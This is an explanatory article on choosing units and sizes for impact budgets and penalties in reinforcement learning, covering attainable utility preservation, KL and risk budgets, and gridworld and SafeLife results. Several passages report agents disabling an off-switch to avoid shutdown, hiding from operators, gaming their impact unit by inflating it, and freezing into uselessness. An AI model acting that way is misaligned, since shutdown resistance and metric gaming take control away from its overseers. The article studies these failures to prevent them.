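# Choosing units and magnitudes for impact budgets in reinforcement learning agents

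## What an impact budget is and why its size is hard to state

An impact budget is a limit on how much a reinforcement learning agent may change the world, depart from a reference way of behaving, or risk a defined harm while it pursues its task. The agent gathers as much task reward as it can within the limit, but no amount of reward makes it acceptable to exceed the limit. AI safety researchers are interested in such limits because a reward function seldom includes everything its designer cares about. For example, a robot rewarded only for sorting shelves has no incentive to avoid disturbing the rest of the building.

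The size of an impact budget is hard to state because impact has no agreed unit. Drivers can obey a speed limit because kilometres and hours mean the same thing to everyone, but a limit of 5 on one impact measure can permit an action that a limit of 5 on another forbids.

### Reward, policy, discount factor and Q-value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, a program that acts in an environment step by step and learns from the results. At each step the agent takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to that action and the current state of the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of these rewards. The rewards can be on any convenient scale, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. An agent that prefers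 a plan worth 1 point to a plan worth 0.5 will also prefer it when the plans are worth 10 points and 5.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability in each state. For example, a robot might take the left corridor nine times in ten and the right corridor otherwise. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used γ = 0.996 as the default in its small grid worlds, so a reward 100 steps away kept about 67% of its value. At γ = 0.9, it would have kept less than 0.01%.

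A Q-value combines all of these. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Comparing an action's Q-value with that of the no-op (doing nothing) shows how much the action helps or hurts a given goal.

### The penalty form and the budget form

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early statement of how to make an agent care about its own impact. They imagined a very capable AI with a modest goal, such as filtering one person's spam, and wrote its utility as

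U = u − μR.

Here u scores the goal, R grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ sets how much low impact matters relative to the goal. R compares the actual world with a baseline, which in their case was a world where nobody had ever managed to switch the AI on. R has no upper bound, but they wanted u to have one, with a score near it fairly easy to reach, so that the AI could not offset a huge R with an even larger gain in u.

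Later work has mostly kept this form but changed the notation. Let I be the impact measure, a function that assigns a non-negative number to how much a plan changes things compared with the baseline, and let λ be the penalty weight. In the penalty form, the agent maximizes u − λI, while in the budget form it maximizes u subject to I ≤ b, where b is a limit. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) presents the two together; TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*. Outside the impact literature, the budget form has a longer history as the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent seeks the most reward among policies whose expected costs stay below stated thresholds.

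A small example makes the difference concrete. A warehouse robot can carry out one of four plans:

| Plan | Task utility u | Impact I |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Sort one shelf | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rearrange an aisle | 0.6 | 3 |
| Rebuild the warehouse | 1.0 | 5 |

Rebuilding the warehouse scores best on the task but is catastrophic, because the robot tears out the racking and probably some walls to reach a perfect layout. With no restraint, the robot rebuilds. A budget of b = 2 allows only idling and shelf-sorting, so the robot sorts the shelf. It makes the same choice under a penalty weight of λ = 0.2. Sorting the shelf then nets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while rearranging the aisle nets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and rebuilding nets 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, no better than idling.

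### Why designers turn to budgets

A limit may be unnecessary if one suitable λ is enough, but the case for limits is stronger when an agent has several cautious mechanisms at once. Suppose sorting a shelf is worth 0.5, and the warehouse team penalizes the robot by 0.2 each for impact, for straying from the habits of human workers and for the chance of breaking stock. With any one of these penalties, sorting the shelf has a net value of 0.3. With all three, the net value is −0.1 and the robot stays idle, even though no single penalty is large. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, sum the deviations flagged by several evaluators into one penalty and prove that, beyond some weight, their agent always picks the baseline action. Budgets do not add up in this way. Together they can still rule out every useful plan, but each rejected plan has broken at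 least one limit that the designer can name.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly penalties become hard to tune as more are added together. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty for each lapse and tried seven weights per penalty, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that complied, and many of those agents also did the task well. When they added the terrain requirement, 2 of 49 combinations worked. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. The grid was coarse and may have missed good combinations. Not all the failures came from excessive caution,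 since some agents ignored a requirement. Still, when every training run costs money, finding nothing in 343 attempts is reason enough to look for another method.

Penalties also leave the amount of impact open. They set how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact, but the total depends on what the agent does. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that, for spending limits, a cost penalty sets one trade-off between success and expense but gives no direct control over how often the agent overspends. In an experiment in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent had to regulate blood sugar with a limited number of interventions. The experimenters replaced the hard limit with a penalty of weight 0.1 and removed the remaining budget from what the agent could observe, but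 otherwise left the learner unchanged. The agent then used 82.6 interventions per episode, 106.5% over the allowance. A heavier weight might have reduced that number, but the designer would have had to find that weight, whereas the allowance was already a number of interventions.

Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, raised a different worry, that an agent under a penalty would still choose a plan with astronomical impact if the plan's utility were large enough to outweigh the penalty. TurnTrout replied that utility in that setting lies between 0 and 1, a precaution Armstrong and Levinstein also took. The precaution works only if the designer has actually bounded the reward. If a bug scored the rebuilt warehouse at 100 instead of 1, a robot with a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 would rebuild for a net score of 99, while a robot with a budget of b = 2 would keep sorting its shelf.

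A budget is still hard to set. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) calls constraints a more natural way of quantifying safety requirements. That seems right for a requirement such as "no more than one collision a month", but it is much less obvious for one such as "no more than 2 units of impact".

### Three quantities and their units

Designers have put limits on at least three different things, and each comes in its own unit.

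Attainable utility is the most value the agent could still obtain for a given goal from its current state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact measure that Turner and colleagues introduced, adds up the changes in attainable utility over a set of auxiliary goals. In their example, spilling paint sets back every goal that involves a clean floor, so it registers as impact even if the task reward doesn't depend on the floor. The measure takes its unit from the auxiliary rewards, whose scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 doesn't change the best way to pursue each goal, but it makes every difference between Q-values, and so the measured impact of every action, ten times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the sum by a scale.

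A **divergence budget** limits how far the agent's policy may depart from a reference policy that the designer trusts. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, averaged over what the new policy does. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Such limits are routine in reinforcement learning. The standard training algorithms TRPO and PPO use KL divergence to keep the policy from deviating too far during learning, as *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) notes. The nat has a fixed mathematical definition, unlike the unit of attainable utility, but it is still not easy to think in. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from human preferences, is built around a divergence limit but lets the user specify an effective number of data samples instead, because people often find that number more intuitive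 to choose.

A risk budget limits the probability, rate or expected amount of a defined harm over a stated period. Its unit can be as plain as broken items per month, but the number still depends on how costs are added up over time. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, multiply the discounted sum of costs by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average per step. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a harm with a cost of 1 occurs on one step in a hundred, their convention gives a cost of 0.01 and the plain discounted sum gives a cost of 1. A threshold copied from one convention to the other would therefore be off by a factor of 100.

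No conversion rate between the three units follows from the measures themselves. Suppose the reference policy sends the robot down either of two equivalent corridors with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the left one. The KL divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even though nothing anyone cares about has changed. If instead the new policy's only difference is that it raises the chance of toppling a rack from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence between the two distributions over "topples" and "does not topple" is about 0.014 nats, roughly a fiftieth of the divergence for the harmless change.

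Extra facts can link the units. For example, a designer who knows how often the reference policy causes a harm can work out how often a policy within a given number of nats of it might cause the same harm. That link depends on a fact about warehouses and racks, so the designer has to establish it again for each new setting. Wolf and colleagues can therefore handle a cost limit and a KL limit with the same mathematics while giving each its own threshold, c_max for cost and R_max for divergence, and their framework neither provides nor needs a conversion between them.

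### What a change of units does to b and λ

An impact penalty is subtracted from the reward, so it needs an exchange rate between the two. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the penalty's weight, λ, must generally also convert units so that the impact term is comparable with the reward. They exempt measures such as AUP, which are already in units of utility. Even these may still need rescaling, because the utility of an auxiliary goal is not necessarily on the same scale as the task reward.

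Turner and colleagues loosely describe λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward function might be wrong, which is a judgment about caution. But λ also converts units of impact into units of reward. Because λ is the product of the two, nobody can tell from λ = 0.2 alone whether the designer was very cautious or chose large units for impact.

Suppose a new version of the impact software reports every impact in numbers ten times larger, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Sorting a shelf now has impact 10, rearranging an aisle 30 and rebuilding 50. With λ still at 0.2, sorting the shelf nets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the robot stays idle. With b still at 2, it also stays idle, because every other plan exceeds the limit. To restore the old behaviour, the designer must multiply b by 10 and divide λ by 10.

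Suppose instead that someone multiplies the task reward by 10, perhaps to help training. Sorting the shelf now scores 5 and rebuilding scores 10. At λ = 0.2, the shelf nets 4.8 and the rebuilt warehouse nets 9, so the robot chooses to rebuild. The designer must multiply λ by 10 to stop it. The budget can stay the same, because b = 2 still rules out everything beyond the shelf.

| Change in the numbers | Budget b | Penalty weight λ |
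|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2 |
| Impact × 10 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Task reward × 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Both × 10 | 20 | 0.2 |

An unnoticed decrease in the impact numbers is more dangerous than an unnoticed increase. An increase leaves the robot idle, which somebody will soon spot, but a decrease leads to a catastrophe under either form. If the software reports impacts ten times smaller, rebuilding has impact 0.5, which is well within b = 2 and incurs a penalty of only 0.1 at λ = 0.2.

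TurnTrout proved the general version as Proposition 12 of the post. As the designer loosens the restraint, starting from a setting of zero, the possible settings divide into ranges, each with its own best plan. In the budget form, multiplying u by a positive constant doesn't change these ranges, while multiplying I by a positive constant scales them all by the same factor. In the penalty form, the ranges stay the same only if u and I are multiplied by the same constant. TurnTrout uses the inverse of λ and describes it as an exchange rate, in units of impact per unit of utility, whereas a budget is measured only in units of impact.

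The proposition also shows an advantage of the penalty. Adding the same constant to every plan's impact does not change how a penalty ranks plans, because every plan loses the same amount, but it can change which plans a budget allows. If the measure assigned an impact of 1.5 to staying idle and raised every other plan by 1.5 as well, sorting the shelf would have an impact of 2.5, and b = 2 would forbid it. A budget therefore needs a fixed zero as well as a fixed unit. AUP supplies the zero by comparing each action with the no-op, so doing nothing always has an impact of 0.

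Experiments confirm that penalty weights transfer poorly between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest tested weight up to which an agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns with no penalty. Across five simulated environments, that weight was 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. Some of the spread must come from the tasks, since avoiding costs is harder in some than in others. The tested weights were also about a factor of three apart, so these values are approximate. Even so, a weight of 30 would be far outside the usable range in DarkRoom.

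With a budget, the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between impact and task reward, but still has to state the limit in the unit of whatever is being limited. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists as one weakness of constrained Markov decision processes that the threshold often needs much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. Roy and colleagues cite a team that had to train an agent without any limit to learn the typical range of costs before it could pick sensible thresholds. Roy and colleagues avoid this by restricting costs to indicators, which equal 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. After normalization, the threshold is a frequency between 0 and 1, so a designer can specify "on forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time" without having run anything. Attainable-utility impact has no such event to count,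 so its designer has to construct the unit.

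## Choosing the unit for attainable-utility impact

AUP divides the summed changes in attainable utility by a number the designer chooses, which Turner and colleagues call SCALE. An impact of 1 therefore means that the summed changes equal SCALE.

### Computing the penalty

For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares the Q-value of an action a with the Q-value of the no-op. The penalty is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

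PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Suppose a warehouse robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and staying near the loading dock. After a no-op, their Q-values are 120 and 80. If the robot drives through an open tin of paint, the first falls to 20. The second rises to 84, because the robot is now closer to the dock. The penalty is 100 + 4 = 104.

The robot is penalized for the gain as well as the loss because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could hide from them. Hiding would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with shutdown, so it would incur no penalty if only losses counted.

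The comparison with the no-op restarts at every step, so the robot is penalized for the spill only when it happens, not at each later step while the paint stays on the floor.

Like the scale of the auxiliary rewards, the number of goals is up to the designer, so 104 means little on its own. The figure also depends on the discount factor, since a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 250 at γ = 0.996 but only 10 at γ = 0.9. Dividing by SCALE is meant to remove this arbitrariness. The agent then maximizes

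R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

### Two choices of SCALE

Turner and colleagues offer two options. The **total-utility scale** is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values after a no-op, which is the total the agent could still attain for its auxiliary goals if it waited a step. For the robot this is 120 + 80 = 200, so the spill has an impact of 0.52. This scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. The **reference-action scale** is the penalty of some mild action. If rolling forward one metre has a penalty of 4, the spill has an impact of 26.

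A sound unit should not change when the designer rewrites the auxiliary rewards in an equivalent form, such as by multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding the same constant at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying by c also multiplies the penalty by c, while adding b leaves the penalty unchanged. Adding b raises every Q-value by b/(1 − γ), which cancels when the agent subtracts one Q-value from another.

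A reference-action scale is itself a penalty, so it changes in the same way as the penalty it divides, and the ratio stays fixed. The total-utility scale also cancels multiplication, but an added constant still changes it because it sums Q-values rather than differences between them.

The effect can be large. With γ = 0.996 and one auxiliary goal that yields 0.5 per step, the Q-value is 125. Suppose one action lowers it by 25 and a mild reference action lowers it by 5.

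| Auxiliary rewards | Q after no-op | Penalty | Impact, total-utility scale | Impact, reference-action scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 125 | 25 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1,250 | 250 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 added at every step | 375 | 25 | 0.067 | 5 |

Adding 1 to the reward raises every Q-value by 250. The agent would pursue the auxiliary goal as before, but the same action's impact on the total-utility scale would fall to a third. The designer would have to triple λ, or cut the budget to a third, to keep the same restraint. This mistake is easy to make because a designer whose auxiliary rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5 must add a constant to make them positive before using this scale, and the size of that constant determines how cautious the agent is.

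The proof applies the same constants to the whole auxiliary set, and this condition matters in practice. Suppose two goals each have a Q-value of 125 after a no-op, and an action lowers one of these values by 25 and leaves the other unchanged. The impact on the total-utility scale is 25/250 = 0.1. If a programmer multiplies only the affected goal's rewards by 10, the impact becomes 250/1,375, or about 0.18. Dividing each goal's change by that goal's own Q-value, and then averaging, would avoid this problem.

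The other condition is that the added constant continues forever. If rewards stop when an episode ends, an extra 1 per step gives the agent more to lose by ending it. In the table's example, the agent would lose 375 instead of 125 by ending the episode. The impact of ending it would rise from 25 to 75 on the reference-action scale, so the constant can change impact even on this scale.

### What an impact of 1 means

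A clear advantage of the total-utility scale is that losing all attainable utility always has an impact of exactly 1. In most of the test environments that Turner and colleagues used, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which ended the episode. Every auxiliary Q-value then dropped to zero, so the penalty equalled SCALE and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, the agent should avoid the goal. This threshold doesn't depend on the auxiliary rewards or the layout of the environment, so a designer can calculate it before training.

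A budget on this scale is also easy to explain. A limit of 0.2 per action means that no action may change attainable utility by more than a fifth of what it would be if the agent waited. Impact can exceed 1 because gains count as well as losses. For example, an action that raises total attainable utility from 10 to 40 has an impact of 3.

A bigger difficulty is that finishing the task and destroying everything can have the same impact. A limit below 1 on each action would stop the agent from reaching the goal cell, while a limit of 1 would let it ruin every auxiliary goal on the way. The penalty form doesn't have this problem because the agent incurs a penalty of λ for finishing by any route, so damage along the way adds a further penalty that it can avoid. A budget would have to exempt the final step or limit the plan's total impact to slightly more than 1.

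### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small worlds made of square cells in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each contains a particular side effect.

| Environment | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
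| Correction | Disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

For each trial, they generated 30 auxiliary reward functions by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These functions did not refer to crates, people or vases. They used the total-utility scale with λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, and trained each agent for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, so doing both scored −1. The agent never observed the deduction. They averaged these scores over 50 trials.

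An AUP agent that could plan nine steps ahead achieved the best outcome in all five environments. A Q-learning agent with no penalty failed in Options, Damage and Correction.

Several variants show how much an agent's behavior depends on the impact measure's zero point. An agent that compared each action with the starting state stopped the pallet in Interference, because the pallet's normal progress counted as a change. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted rescued the vase in Offset, collected its reward and then returned the vase to the belt, because the vase would have broken had the agent never acted. A variant that counted only decreases in attainable utility disabled the off-switch.

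The parameter sweeps used a simpler agent that learned without a model and did not plan ahead. Lowering λ far enough brought back the side effect in Options. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal, as the formula predicts. Low values of γ discouraged the agent from moving. In Options, performance was best near γ = 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary Q-values took more experience to learn.

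Turner and colleagues report that five auxiliary functions were enough. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the experiments. He repeats that figure in the relevant chapter but says in the conclusion that the gridworlds required over a dozen. Five is probably best read as a minimum. That so few random goals worked suggests that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, which is the assumption behind AUP.

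### How a unit fails

**Denominators close to zero.** The total-utility scale, SCALE, is tiny when waiting would leave the agent with almost nothing to attain, such as one step before shutdown. A difference of 0.1 between two Q-values is negligible if SCALE is 125. If SCALE is 0.5, the same difference has an impact of 0.2, even though it may only be a learning error. In Turner and colleagues' convergence proof, the error allowed in the auxiliary estimates shrinks roughly with the square of the smallest SCALE, so a SCALE ten times smaller needs estimates about a hundred times more accurate.

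A reference action can fail in the same way. Rolling forward has no effect when the robot is against a wall, so its penalty there is zero and the ratio is undefined. The designer will see isolated spikes in the logged impact, or an agent that freezes in a few places. Logging SCALE next to the impact shows the cause. Setting a minimum for SCALE removes the spikes, but the designer has to choose that minimum.

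**Discount and horizon.** If an auxiliary goal yields 1 per step in one cell and nothing elsewhere, a step away from that cell has an impact of 1 − γ on the total-utility scale. This is 0.004 at γ = 0.996 but 0.1 at γ = 0.9, where ten such steps have as much impact as losing the goal altogether. Random rewards soften this effect because they spread value over many cells, but the effect explains why agents with a low γ avoided moving.

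If the designer instead makes that one step the reference action, a step has an impact of 1 at any discount factor, but destroying the rewarding cell has an impact of 1/(1 − γ). A budget of 20 therefore forbids the destruction at γ = 0.996, where its impact is 250, but permits it at γ = 0.9, where its impact is 10.

The length of the comparison also matters. In Correction, the agent has two steps to disable the off-switch. If an auxiliary goal yields 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is only 1, although obeying the shutdown would have lost nearly all of that value. The agent without a plan therefore disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. The planning agent compared acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, so its comparison included the shutdown.

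**A changed auxiliary set.** Suppose a designer doubles the auxiliary set by adding 30 goals that a spill doesn't affect, with Q-values similar to those of the existing goals. The total-utility scale doubles while the penalty stays the same, so the spill's impact halves. Drawing a new random set also changes the measured impact. Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, to bound the number of functions needed for a given accuracy. Under this bound, halving the error takes about four times as many functions. A designer can detect the change by replaying the same recorded actions with both sets and comparing the impacts.

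When an agent gains attainable utility, it also increases the total utility by which its impact is divided. A change of 25 has an impact of 0.2 when the total is 125, but 0.1 after the total has doubled. The gain counts as impact when the agent makes it, but every later change of a given size counts for less. In the logs, similar actions will appear to have less and less impact as the agent becomes more capable.

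### SafeLife and later versions

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid come to life or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Any disturbance to green patterns counted as a side effect and did not affect the reward.

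They dropped SCALE and divided the sum of the changes by the number of auxiliary functions. The main settings in the two sets of experiments were:

| Setting | Gridworlds | SafeLife |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty divided by | Total attainable utility after a no-op | Number of auxiliary functions |
| Auxiliary functions | 30 | 1 |
| Source of auxiliary rewards | A random number for each state | A learned one-number summary of the screen |
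| Discount factor γ | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Penalty weight λ | 0.67 | Raised from 0.001 to 0.1 |

The penalty weight λ was raised gradually because an agent that faces a heavy penalty early in training may settle on doing nothing before it learns the task.

The SafeLife and gridworld λ values are in different units, so the smaller SafeLife value does not imply a weaker penalty. If an auxiliary goal yields 0.5 per step, losing it completely subtracts 0.67 from the task reward under the gridworld formula. Under the SafeLife formula, the lost Q-value is 0.5/0.03, or about 16.7, so a λ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.67. At γ = 0.996, the same λ would give a penalty of 12.5.

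Averaging removes the effect of the number of auxiliary reward functions, but the scale of the rewards still matters. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward with a neural network trained anew for each trial, and they note that this reward is not comparable across trials. The same λ of 0.1 could therefore make the agent more cautious in one trial than in another. Their results did vary across the randomly generated levels, although differences between the levels could also explain this.

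Still, the settings, tuned on one task and then used on all four, transferred fairly well. Compared with a PPO agent with no penalty, the AUP agent caused 28% as many side effects on the tuning task and 39%, 63% and about 75% as many on the other three. Its reward was 11% higher than the PPO agent's on the task with the 39% figure, the only one where cells appear at random, and lower on the task with the 63% figure.

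In a separate sweep, they tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving with further increases. The gridworld formula had predicted where refusal would begin, but without SCALE they had to find the usable range by experiment. One auxiliary function worked well, while four or eight did worse, the opposite of the gridworld pattern. They had no firm explanation, and Turner's thesis still lists the number of functions needed as an open question.

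Two more recent methods fix the unit without SCALE. Overman and Bayati omit it because their method adjusts λ during use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) requires every auxiliary utility to lie between 0 and 1. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it computes each utility's expected value from its beliefs before and after acting. The penalty is the average change in these values, so it also lies between 0 and 1 and needs no further scaling.

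The bounds do not fully settle the unit. If u is an auxiliary utility between 0 and 1, then 0.9 + 0.1u also lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every outcome in the same order, but it changes only a tenth as much. Nayebi then sets the weight on impact relative to the weight on task reward by the condition

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅.

Here α₄ is the weight on impact, α₅ is the weight on the task, and the task reward lies between −B and B. The condition makes an impact of size |c_min| outweigh the largest possible difference in task reward. With B = 1, the impact weight must be more than 20 times the task weight if |c_min| is 0.1, and more than 200 times if it is 0.01. Someone still has to decide the smallest impact that should count, and Nayebi leaves automatic calibration of the weights to future work.

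*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) applies a related idea to changes in state variables, such as an object's position, rather than to attainable utility. Its agents learn skills that change chosen variables and leave the others alone. Each of the other variables has a penalty weight of λ divided by the largest possible difference in that variable, so each adds a penalty between 0 and λ. Because of this division, multiplying a variable by a constant or adding one to it doesn't change the penalty. The same approach would work for AUP if the designer knew the highest and lowest attainable utility for each auxiliary goal, but those extremes are much harder to find for a Q-function than for a position on a grid.

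*Focused Skill Discovery* puts every variable on a common scale but still uses λ = 10 for two of its learning algorithms and λ = 2 for a third. Dividing by the range makes the impacts comparable with one another, but not with each algorithm's reward. Under a budget, the designer would still have to decide what fraction of each range the agent may use. A reference action makes that decision more concrete, because the designer can state the limit as a multiple of a familiar impact, such as that of making one paperclip.

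## Measuring the budget against a reference action

TurnTrout's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) built its proposal around a reference action, a year before *Conservative Agency* offered a mild action as one form of SCALE. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The measured impact of sending the signal is one impact unit, and the agent's budget is N units, where N is a whole number. The designer can therefore state the budget as "five paperclips' worth" instead of a decimal.

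### The scaled penalty and the refusal threshold

The post measures impact much as the later AUP formula does, but each auxiliary goal's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the weights on the goals add up to at most 1. The penalty for any single action therefore also lies between 0 and 1. The idealized auxiliary set contains every computable utility function, with less weight on more complicated ones, but a real agent would need a short list.

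The agent ranks its plans by

u′ = u − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N × ImpactUnit).

Here u is the task utility, which also lies between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the actions in the plan. If the paperclip signal has a penalty of 0.002 and N = 5, the allowance is 0.01, and an action's scaled penalty is its penalty divided by 0.01.

| Action | Penalty | Impact in paperclips | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
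| Make one paperclip | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cross the room | 0.006 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Rewire a factory | 0.5 | 250 | 50 |

TurnTrout proved that the agent never chooses an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. The task is worth at most 1, and later actions can't reduce the total penalty because penalties can't be negative, so any plan that starts with rewiring the factory has a value below zero. Doing nothing has no penalty and is worth at least zero, so the agent prefers it. The result holds for any task utility between 0 and 1, even a badly specified one, as long as the agent estimates its impacts correctly. In the comments, TurnTrout noted that the version in *Conservative Agency* doesn't have the same properties because it doesn't bound the agent's lifetime reward.

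The post calls N a budget, but the formula uses it to scale a penalty. A true budget of 0.01 would let the robot cross the room without penalty, but the formula gives crossing a penalty of 0.6, so the robot crosses only if doing so raises its task utility by more than that. An allowance of 0.01 is the same as a penalty weight of λ = 100, which imposes a hard limit on impact only because task utility is bounded. The hard limit disappears if N is too large. The penalty before weighting never exceeds 1, so with a unit of 0.002, an N of 500 or more does not rule out any single action.

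The formula penalizes only future plans, so an agent could use up its allowance and then use it again. In the post's example, pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected utility of 0.5. The agent would never plan more than five presses, but if it kept being unlucky, it would keep starting new plans. TurnTrout therefore subtracts all past scaled penalties from any plan that involves acting, and resets the total only at the end of an epoch, a long period such as 100 years. With N = 5, a robot that has crossed the room has 0.4 of its allowance left. It can't cross back before the next epoch, because the two crossings would have a combined penalty of 1.2.

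The threshold also applies to resisting shutdown. In one of the post's examples, an agent on a row of three squares expects with 95% probability that a human will switch it off. Each of its three auxiliary goals is to be on a different square. Disabling the off-switch would keep all three goals attainable, so the penalty for disabling it is 0.95. With a unit of 0.5 and N = 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone whatever its task. With N = 2, the scaled penalty would be 0.95, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent leaves the switch alone.

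### Which action, in which state, over what period

A good reference action has a small but real effect that people already accept. Making a paperclip, for example, uses energy, which slightly reduces what the agent can do for almost any other goal. Some agents have no obvious equivalent. One commenter asked what the reference action would be for a chatbot, whose actions are strings of text. Every meaningful reply may look far too impactful when measured against a meaningless string. If the reference is instead an imitation of what a human would say, the unit will occasionally be enormous, because people sometimes say things with huge consequences.

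TurnTrout replied that the designer would raise N step by step in either case, and would stop sooner with the human imitation. The commenter answered that no fixed N would help if the unit sometimes increases sharply, because an N small enough to be safe during an increase would leave the agent useless the rest of the time. That seems right for a unit that the agent re-estimates at every step, although TurnTrout expected less variation than the commenter did.

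The agent re-estimates the unit because the same action has more impact in some states than in others. When a robot's battery is nearly empty, making a paperclip and crossing the room each use up a larger share of what it can still do. If both impacts rise fivefold, crossing the room still has three times the impact of making a paperclip. TurnTrout suspected that impacts would scale together over a long enough horizon, but didn't prove it.

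Alternatively, the designer can measure the unit once, in a quiet state they choose, and keep it fixed. The agent could not manipulate such a unit, and an auditor could check it. But a new auxiliary set or a longer horizon would change every other impact without changing the unit, so the designer would have to measure the unit again after each such change.

The designer also has to decide when to measure the effects. In the post, each action has two penalties, and the agent counts only the larger. The immediate penalty compares attainable utilities from the next step onwards, so it includes effects that fade, such as a temporary self-improvement. To include effects that take time to develop, the long-term penalty compares attainable utilities after the agent has finished its plan and waited. Some impact may go uncounted if it appears only in the smaller penalty, but the larger is always at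 least half their sum, so halving N is enough to compensate.

The agent measures the paperclip's impact using only the immediate penalty, so that the unit reflects little besides the energy spent. Nearly every action also slightly changes the chance that people will later switch the agent off, and this change affects the long-term penalty. Leaving it out keeps the unit small. But other actions are still penalized for it, so their impact in paperclips can include an effect that the unit omits.

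### Safeguards on the unit

Dividing by the unit gives the agent a reason to make the unit larger. If it connected the paperclip signal to a steel mill, the signal's impact would rise and everything else would look small by comparison. TurnTrout proposed several safeguards:

- Any action that the agent expects to increase the unit gets a scaled penalty of 1.01, just over the refusal threshold.
- The agent measures about 50 similar small actions and takes the smallest impact that isn't zero, in case one of them has an unusually large effect.
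- It repeats this at every step and uses the smallest non-zero value it has ever calculated.
- If the current estimate of the unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets a scaled penalty of 1.01. The agent stops, and its operators can take it offline.

A commenter expected the first safeguard to block about half of all actions, since an arbitrary action is about as likely to raise the unit slightly as to lower it. TurnTrout called this a great point. But the running minimum seems to make that safeguard unnecessary. Once the agent has recorded a unit of 0.002, connecting the signal to a steel mill can't raise it, because the agent keeps the lower value. The same reasoning applies to the worry about human imitation, since a sudden leap in the unit would not loosen the limit. The first measurement still has to be sound, so the designer should make it before the agent can act.

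The running minimum has a serious drawback. By definition, the unit can shrink but never grow. Suppose the robot measures 0.002 thousands of times and then, because of a learning error, measures 0.000001 once. The allowance falls from 0.01 to 0.000005. Crossing the room then has a scaled penalty of 1,200, and making a paperclip has one of 400. The robot does nothing from then on, because no later measurement can raise the unit. Excluding zeros doesn't help, since the faulty value is not exactly zero.

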